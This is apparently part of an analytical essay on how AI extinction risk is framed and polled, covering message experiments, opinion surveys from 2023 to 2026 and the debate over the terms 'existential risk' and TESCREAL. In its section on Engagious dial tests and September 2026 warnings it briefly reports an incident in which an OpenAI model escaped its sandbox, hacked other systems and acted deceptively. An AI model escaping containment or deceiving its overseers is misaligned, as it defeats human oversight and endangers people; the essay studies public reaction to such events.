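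None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT had made almost everything about AI more popular, and grants for AI ethics might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The search model also assumes that no hidden factor influenced several subjects at once, which is unlikely.

Extinction may not have attracted enough public attention to draw much away from other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* includes worldwide Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement appeared but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

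Some people do think that extinction competes with other problems, including problems unrelated to AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed with the extinction statement said that other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change. These people kept their other concern and rejected the statement.

### Whole articles and single sentences

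In an American survey experiment in May 2024, one group read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. Another group read an article of similar length on AI's dangers in the same areas, for example that students might no longer learn to write. The comparison group read only a short definition of AI. The table gives the changes relative to that group, on seven-point scales.

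| Judgement | After the benefits article | After the dangers article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have positive effects on jobs, health care and so on | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| The federal government should regulate AI | no clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no clear change | +0.31 |

The article about AI's dangers changed beliefs about AI two to three times as much as the article about its benefits did. It also slightly reduced people's trust in science to solve problems, by 0.22 points. But it raised support for regulation much less than it changed beliefs about AI's effects. Someone can think that AI will be bad for schools without wanting the government to act.

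These effects may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read. The final comparison group had 1,330 people, and the article groups had 829 and 877. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the comparison group.

In an earlier American experiment, participants read either a single sentence about AI's potential effects or none. Support for developing AI was 58% among those who read none, 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity".

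The articles may have had more effect because they were longer or because their examples were closer to everyday life. If a sentence about the end of humanity lowers support by only about three percentage points, replacing "risk" with "threat" in such a sentence will probably have a smaller effect. Reliably detecting even a three-point effect would take more than 4,000 people per group.

A German experiment with 862 people varied both the argument in articles about AI and the language used to describe it. Readers trusted AI more when the article stressed progress rather than risk, and when it described AI in machine-like rather than human-like terms. The word "threat" might also lower trust, though a single word probably influences readers less than the language of a whole article.

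### Putting people back into the picture

The sentence "AI is a threat to humanity" does not mention the people who build AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports tests of messages that do. The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, surveyed 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had used a chatbot, and published the results in May 2026. The messages were about bias and other social harms, not extinction.

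Two of the messages explained that people choose the data, design the system, check its results and decide how to use them. One added that these people's biases affect the results. Readers of the two messages agreed less with the claim that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6%, than people who read nothing. Only one of these differences was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the other met a looser one.

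The institute also had some participants read that AI "echoes" society's biases and others read a nearly identical text saying that it "amplifies" them, which suggests that AI makes the biases worse rather than only repeating them. But the researchers compared each text with no text, rather than comparing the two directly. The basic "echo" text raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by less than 2%, which could easily be chance. A version that added a passage about powerful people's control of society raised it by 6.5%, but because of the added passage, this increase is little evidence of the effect of the word "echo".

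Each wave of the survey had 7 to 15 groups, with about 225 people in each if the institute divided them evenly. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or more, so the survey would probably have missed a small difference between "echo" and "amplify" even if the researchers had looked for one.

The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. This advice is similar to the finding on fear appeals that warnings work better when they include a remedy.

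### A talk about everyone dying

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard a much longer argument about human extinction from AI, given by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections. The audience then asked questions.

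*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move by whole ranges. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

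Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This is consistent with people reacting less to arguments they have already heard, although ten people are far too few to establish a pattern.

There was no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an hour-long argument for doing so. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If they left early because the talk did not convince them, the results overstate its effect. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of the 89 agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

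The survey is still a small piece of evidence against the idea that blunt talk of death always makes people stop listening. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses the title of Soares's book as an example of a message that most people would probably dismiss, because reminders of death trigger psychological defences, but it concedes that there is no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the underlying theory in their much larger collection of fear appeals. However, most of the Harvard audience were not people who, according to such a theory, would be likely to dismiss the message.

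### Which messages people choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, examined which messages people thought would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Headline and article experiments instead measure what people believe after reading a message.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

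Score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Across the survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people had chosen a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, its score would be (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2. A message chosen equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

Messages about jobs came first on average, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. The detailed results vary more than the paper's abstract suggests. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, while messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest people.

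One poor message could pull down a whole theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of a message written as if by someone whose AI therapist had made them "doubt what's even real anymore". The other two mental health messages averaged zero. Existential risk also had only three messages, so its low score may partly reflect how the team wrote them.

A ranking of messages doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition, one about children would persuade 10, and one about extinction would persuade 8. The extinction message would often lose in a forced choice and get a negative score, even though it worked nearly as well as the others. If none of the messages persuaded anybody, one would still rank first. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by running an experiment with a comparison group that reads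 no message.

MaxDiff also relies on people to predict their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the danger to their own job as a reason for political action, because they often considered retraining their own responsibility. The most compelling theme might therefore produce fewer letters to politicians than its score suggests.

The team had a campaign in mind. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues that the public needs to demand stronger rules on AI. But the authors say they already worry about extinction themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to do badly. They hope that laws passed because of chatbots' effects on children, such as requirements for testing before release, will later help to prevent catastrophes. They ran the survey almost a year before attention to extinction surged in September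 2026, and the ranking may have changed since.

### Newer tests of willingness to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The researchers measured people's willingness to act after they read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder who wants the AI safety movement to change its message, gives some of the scores, on an index with a maximum of 100.

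| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

This result deserves more weight than the MaxDiff ranking because the trial assigned people to messages at random and because more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. But the extinction text's score of 14 against 100 doesn't necessarily mean it produced a seventh as much action, since an index can exaggerate small differences. The American ranking, where jobs came first, also left out environmental harms, and which theme comes first depends partly on which others the researchers include.

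According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the researchers did not assign people to be angry, so people already inclined to protest may have been quicker to anger.

The post also compares a London protest about extinction, which drew about 300 people in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and a data centre affects its neighbours directly, so the difference would probably remain whatever words the London protesters used. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for its message tests, Social Change Lab warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise people outside it.

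The consultancy Engagious tried to make AI catastrophe more believable while keeping it as the subject of the message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in which people typically turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. The tests took place in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

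In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings of catastrophe that had seemed like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

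The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it described AI as "dehumanizing" instead of saying that it makes people "dumber". The focus groups had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the incident. In a separate experiment on AI's environmental effects, it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. If messengers generally matter this little, the executives' names may have hurt the first script less than its lack of an example did.

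The second script also prompted people to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. People reminded of these films may hear hostile intent in a warning whichever noun the speaker uses.

In the first round, people supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, including a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. A campaigner who wants one of those measures may not need to convince people that AI might kill everyone.

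### How a message can persuade and still come last

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines make catastrophe seem more possible. In the MaxDiff survey and the British trial, extinction was the theme least likely to move people. These findings can both be true because the studies measured different things.

Chong and Druckman's sum multiplies each rating by its weight, so one message can change a belief more than another does and still change the attitude less. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a weight of 0.1 and jobs a weight of 0.5. If a message about extinction lowers their rating of AI on catastrophe by 2 points, their attitude falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If a message about jobs lowers their rating of AI on jobs by only 1 point, their attitude falls by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

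Many Americans seem to give catastrophe little weight. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More headlines about extinction might raise the first figure without changing the second.

A different word might change the belief or the weight. "Threat", for instance, could make a catastrophe seem more likely, or more urgent but no more likely. These studies all measured the effects of whole texts, so their results don't show whether a single word has either effect.

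Politicians may also respond differently from the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI, a three-person campaign, with using the warning about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The politicians were not randomly assigned to hear this message, and other arguments may have helped to persuade them. But a politician in a private meeting, like the audience at Harvard, has more time to hear the whole case than someone comparing four slogans in a survey.

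## What opinion polls find when the question is worded differently

In polls from 2026, the share of Americans who think AI might wipe out humanity ranges from 17% to 78%. Some pollsters asked about a "risk" and others about something that could "threaten" human survival. The polls also differ in their dates, samples and answer options, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the two words.

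### The questions side by side

In spring 2026, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Three more polls on similar subjects appeared in September. Public First, a London firm, ran one of them for the news site Politico, and the Express Tribune covers it in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, gives the lower end of that poll's scale in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), and its other figures match the Express Tribune's. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question on human survival, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers harm to people more generally.

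| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April; 1,099 adult citizens from an online panel | How concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very 18%, somewhat 27%, not very 22%, not at all 16%, not sure 18% |
| Public First for Politico | 13 to 15 September; 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, small 15%, none 7% |
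| CBS News | Published 18 September; American adults | Whether people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people | Most did |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; American adults, by telephone | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |

YouGov and Quinnipiac both asked about concern, yet 45% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 73% in Quinnipiac's. Part of the gap comes from people without an opinion. YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who took a side, the shares who were concerned are:

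YouGov: 45 / (45 + 22 + 16) ≈ 54%

Quinnipiac: 73 / (73 + 14 + 11) ≈ 74%

The gap falls from 28 percentage points to 20. This calculation assumes that the unsure people would have divided like everyone else if the interviewer had pressed them, which may not be true.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the strength of the claims in the questions. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of humanity, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival. Quinnipiac's claim is milder because "could" and "potentially" both hedge it, and because something can threaten people's survival without killing them. More people will usually accept a milder claim, even when it uses "threaten", a form of the word that is supposed to be more alarming.

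The CBS News question includes even less severe harm, because an AI model that injured one person would have harmed people. But it covers only AI models that act on their own, whereas Quinnipiac didn't specify who would be using the AI in its survival question. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

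Other pollsters attach a condition to the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects governments to insist on safeguards could agree without being worried.

### One poll, three headlines

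With the Politico poll, the result depends on where a writer draws the line:

Destruction is almost certain: 17%

The risk is at least moderate: 17% + 20% + 26% = 63%

There is at least a small risk: 63% + 15% = 78%

All three figures are accurate, and so is a fourth, that 22% of Americans see little or no risk. A writer could use the 17% to present the fear as a fringe belief or the 78% to present it as common sense. Printing the whole scale, including the 15% or so who didn't answer, would be most informative.

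Even the full scale leaves some doubt about what people meant, because its words aren't tied to numbers. Sputnik mentions two Anthropic employees who had just put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. A respondent who agreed with them might call the risk "small", because 10% is well below even odds. Another might call it "significant", because a one in ten chance of everybody dying is a lot to accept. The first would be treating risk as a probability, and the second as a probability multiplied by how bad the outcome would be, two of the four senses Kasirzadeh distinguishes.

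News reports can change the meaning further. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) drew on the Politico poll, which asked about the size of a risk. People can see a moderate risk in something without being terrified of it. When YouGov let people choose any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared". More people may have been scared by September, but a question about the size of a risk doesn't measure fear.

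### What a middle answer changes

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI for the website Our World in Data. He used only surveys that had recruited people at random. Three of them show how much the results depend on whether people can choose a middle answer. The Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned, more excited, or equally concerned and excited. Gallup asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and offered no middle answer.

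| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative answers per positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | not offered | 34% | 1.6 |

An AI company could truthfully say that one in three Americans expects AI to do more good than harm, while a campaigner could cite the poll in which only one in eleven thinks it does. Offering a middle answer seems to draw away more people who would otherwise be positive than people who would otherwise be negative. This is tentative, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life by telephone, while Gallup asked online about AI's effects more generally.

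In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI, however the question was worded. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% said AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% said it was "extremely good". In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and in both parties they outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned.

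Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and cites one such poll to explain why. In it, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Some people on opt-in panels may click through the questions without reading them, and a few careless answers distort the result most when the real share is small. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so its figures for extreme answers need particular caution.

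In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine causes was to wipe out humanity. AI was at least somewhat likely to do so according to 44%, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. It's hard to believe that a quarter of Americans really expect an alien invasion, so some of the 44% probably didn't have a firm belief about AI either.

### Rating a danger, ranking it and caring about it

In the same survey, AI ranked seventh of the nine causes. Nuclear weapons came first (70%), followed by world war (67%) and an act of God (62%). People could call any number of causes likely, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine.

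The figures fall sharply when people have to choose a single cause. In another American survey from 2023, an estimated 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. The 4% is consistent with the 44%, because someone can think that AI might well destroy humanity but that nuclear war will probably do so first. If people can choose several causes, the figures should fall in between. YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three in August 2025, and 55% included nuclear war, between the 42% who chose it as the most likely cause and the 70% who rated it as likely.

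In 2016, YouGov began asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and only 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" that year. The share jumped by ten points in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular and newspapers covered the extinction statement (YouGov, 2023). The question asked about causes of "extinction", but YouGov's headline on the results called AI a "top threat to human survival". Newspapers had made a similar substitution when they reported the extinction statement.

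YouGov's American poll in spring 2026 allows a more direct comparison, because the same people rated several dangers from AI on the same scale within a few minutes. The percentages below are the shares who said they were "very concerned".

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% |
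| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% |
| Reinforcement of society's biases | 37% |
| The end of the human race | 18% |

This also helps resolve a known ambiguity in the question. "How concerned are you about the possibility" could mean how much the outcome worries someone given how likely they think it is, or how bad they think it would be. If most people took it the second way, the end of the human race should have come first, since it includes the loss of everybody's job and privacy. It came far behind the other dangers, so many people must have taken the probability into account.

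None of these questions shows whether people think about extinction unprompted. The poll that Jain reported comes closer because it also covered political priorities. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction from AI and put AI among their top two issues, though the poll was taken before the autumn's publicity.

Questions that ask people to rate the importance of a policy give a very different impression. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October on an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents can call all of these very important because the questions don't make them choose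 among them, as a voter picking two issues or a politician with limited time must.

### The same question since 2023

Pollsters who repeat a question word for word can show how far opinion moves when the wording stays the same. YouGov has asked about AI and "the end of the human race on Earth" several times, including in April (YouGov, 2023) and November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024.

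| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points and then rose by nine, although the wording hardly changed. With about 1,100 people in each of the last two polls, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about five points. The gap between "climate change" and "climate crisis" in the experiment by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues was also about five points. Two polls taken a year or two apart can therefore differ by more than a typical change of wording would explain.

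The interviews may still have differed. In the 2026 poll, the question about the human race was the last of the 30 that YouGov published, and most of the earlier ones were about AI. People had just rated dangers such as deepfakes and job losses, which could have made them more anxious about AI in general, or made extinction seem remote beside more familiar problems. The April 2023 question was published on its own.

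In early 2026, YouGov also asked a broader question, about whether "a technology" would end the human race. 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than the 45% who were concerned about AI a few weeks later. The first figure ought to be at least as high, because "a technology" includes AI as well as others, such as nuclear weapons. The difference is small enough to be chance. But if it is real, naming a particular danger makes it easier to imagine, and replacing "technology" with "AI" in an experiment might have a larger effect than replacing "risk" with "threat".

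Overall averages can hide different trends within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen 19 points to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Confidence in AI had already shifted in a similar way. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure barely changed. One plausible reason is that a Republican president had made AI development a priority. The parties remained close on policy, with 62% of Democrats and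 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

How divided the parties look also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A few days later, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". Both polls used the word "risk", but the gap was 10 points in the first and 24 in the second. People may agree that a danger exists but disagree about how serious it is, or the parties may disagree more about AI's risks in general than about extinction.

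### The warnings of September 2026

A comparison of YouGov's 45% in the spring with Quinnipiac's 73% in September also has to account for events between the two polls. In mid-September, people inside the AI companies began to warn the public in unusually blunt terms. Two Anthropic employees gave their 10% estimate, and Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development of advanced AI. The press was also still reporting on how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

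Politico's pollsters were interviewing people that week, and Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its survey as a response to the week's warnings. Many respondents had probably just seen news reports about AI and extinction. A question about AI and human survival would have reminded them of those reports whichever noun it used.

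According to a poll reported by The Express Tribune, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. In the same poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. Opinion was more evenly split when the question mentioned other countries. 43% would accept the United States falling behind if that made AI safer, and 37% would take the risk in order to lead.

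However, there is little direct evidence of how far the warnings changed people's minds. The best test would be a question that one pollster asked in the same words shortly before and after them. Quinnipiac asked such a question, about whether AI will do more harm or good in people's daily lives. In March 55% expected more harm, and in September 53% did. The September warnings evidently didn't turn many more people against AI in general, but they could still have made people more worried about human survival, which was what they were about.

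The warnings can't explain the whole partisan change either, because the parties had already swapped places on confidence in AI by August. The warnings may have widened an existing gap. Trump dismissed the fears and argued that a slowdown would help China, so Republicans heard the warnings and a rebuttal from their own side at the same time.

### Comparing the "risk" poll with the "threat" poll

The two September polls on human survival seem to come closest to a comparison of "risk" and "threaten". Politico asked about a "risk", and 63% thought it was at least moderate. Quinnipiac asked about AI that could "threaten" survival, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned. Both polls covered American adults in the month of the warnings, so the word "threaten" might explain the ten-point difference.

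Those ten points depend on how one counts. If everyone who sees at least a small risk is included, the Politico figure becomes 78%, and "risk" is five points ahead of "threaten". If people without an opinion are left out, the difference disappears:

Politico: 63 / (17 + 46 + 15 + 7) ≈ 74%

Quinnipiac: 73 / (38 + 35 + 14 + 11) ≈ 74%

None of these comparisons is correct, because "moderate risk" and "somewhat concerned" don't measure the same thing. A person who thinks the risk is small may be very concerned about it, and a fatalist may think destruction almost certain and not be concerned at all. "Destroy humanity" is also a stronger phrase than "threaten human survival", and people may admit to different fears online than to a telephone interviewer. Any of these differences could create a ten-point gap or hide one.

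Testing both words within a single poll would avoid the problem. YouGov did something similar in 2023, when it gave three groups different versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question gave no context, 61% when it included an argument for the pause, and 60% when it included arguments on both sides. If Public First had divided its 2,064 respondents between "risk" and "threat" in the same way, and changed nothing else, it could have reliably detected a difference of about six percentage points.

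## Whether others should avoid one movement's vocabulary

Even if an experiment showed that "existential risk" and "extinction risk" alarm people equally, some critics would want the public to stop saying "existential risk". Effective altruists and longtermists made the phrase a technical term, and the critics worry that outsiders who use it also spread the movement's ideas, or help companies that benefit from them.

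Arguments about whether to use the term "existential risk" bear on three questions: whether it describes the danger accurately, whether it persuades people, and whom it associates the speaker with. A doctor who thinks AI could kill everyone may consider the term accurate but avoid it because her colleagues would take her for an effective altruist. A campaigner may use it despite thinking it imprecise, because the minister he wants to persuade already uses it.

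### Values in the definition

The usual definitions of existential risk concern the loss of future value, so anyone who applies them must decide which futures are valuable. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field took its view from three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanists see value in using technology to become something beyond human. Total utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, so they think every additional happy life makes the world better. Strong longtermists often judge an action mainly by its effects on the far future. Someone who holds all three beliefs can assign the future an enormous value. In one estimate, Bostrom puts the number of simulated minds at 10³⁸ per century in our part of the universe alone, assuming that our descendants colonise space and turn planets and stars into computers.

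In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning roughly the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without much technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to put these two outcomes in one category. That seems likely, though they have little direct evidence and call for more surveys of what people want from the far future.

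Newer definitions refer to humanity's "potential" or to "expected value" without specifying what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp think this can hide a speaker's values without removing them. Suppose two people use Greaves's formula with the 90% threshold, and both give the expected future 100 points and extinction 0. The first gives a peaceful world without further technological progress 5 points, and the second gives it 90. Stagnation would then be an existential catastrophe for the first person, who sees a loss of 95 points, but not for the second, who sees a loss of 10. Because both count extinction as an existential catastrophe, they could use the term for years without noticing that they disagree about stagnation.

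Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. Ord could reply that some events, such as a large asteroid strike, would rule out good futures on almost anyone's view. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction but expect much less agreement about anything else. Bostrom, for example, has argued that preventing some catastrophes might take constant surveillance of everybody. People would disagree about whether such surveillance protects humanity's potential or destroys it.

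None of this is a reason to avoid the term "extinction risk". People can agree on what human extinction means without agreeing on why it would be bad. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of future lives. They therefore want researchers to study the probability of extinction and of global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A scientist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without first deciding whether humanity should settle other galaxies.

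Separate terms would also prevent the common mistake of equating existential catastrophe with extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction.

Some effective altruists also think "existential risk" is a bad name, partly because it may weaken the case for preventing extinction. The term covers both extinction, which nearly every moral view condemns, and permanent technological stagnation, which seems disastrous mainly to people who want the universe to contain as many happy minds as possible. A listener who rejects that goal may reject the whole category, including the risk of extinction.

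Many people who aren't utilitarians also fear permanent worldwide tyranny, but a speaker can warn of it without the term "existential risk" by saying "extinction or permanent tyranny". Listeners can then accept one warning and reject the other, which they can't easily do when a single term covers both.

### The "TESCREAL" label

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, object to the ideologies associated with the term "existential risk". They call this "bundle" TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The rationalists here are a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve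 how people reason and make decisions.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the argument. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racist, sexist and ableist attitudes remain common among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. If Gebru and Torres are right, a disability charity that warns of "existential risk" could be lending credibility to people whose systems harm its members.

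In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres also distinguishes the colloquial meaning of "existential risk", human extinction, from the "canonical" meaning tied to the TESCREAL ideologies, and suspects that most people have the colloquial one in mind. If so, this argument is weaker for ordinary speakers, because newspaper readers won't absorb transhumanist ideas from the phrase. The association should matter more among academics, officials and funders, who are more likely to know where the term comes from.

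In Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the label gets both credit and criticism.

Ozy Brennan accepts that the term "TESCREAL" picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky thinks that an AGI built with today's knowledge would wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delay will cost lives. Yet both take it for granted that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most policies but share a belief in elections and free speech.

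Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and some people who work to prevent engineered pandemics also give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Brennan sees the real disagreement as one about facts. People who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years worry most about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change.

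Torres's own position partly supports this, because Torres is one of the movement's best-known critics and also warns of extinction. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to help people escape the Earth before the Sun sterilises it in about a billion years.

Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on the history of the words it uses. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statisticians the term "regression". A medical researcher who runs a regression to test a drug doesn't endorse Galton's views on heredity, and those views don't make the result less accurate.

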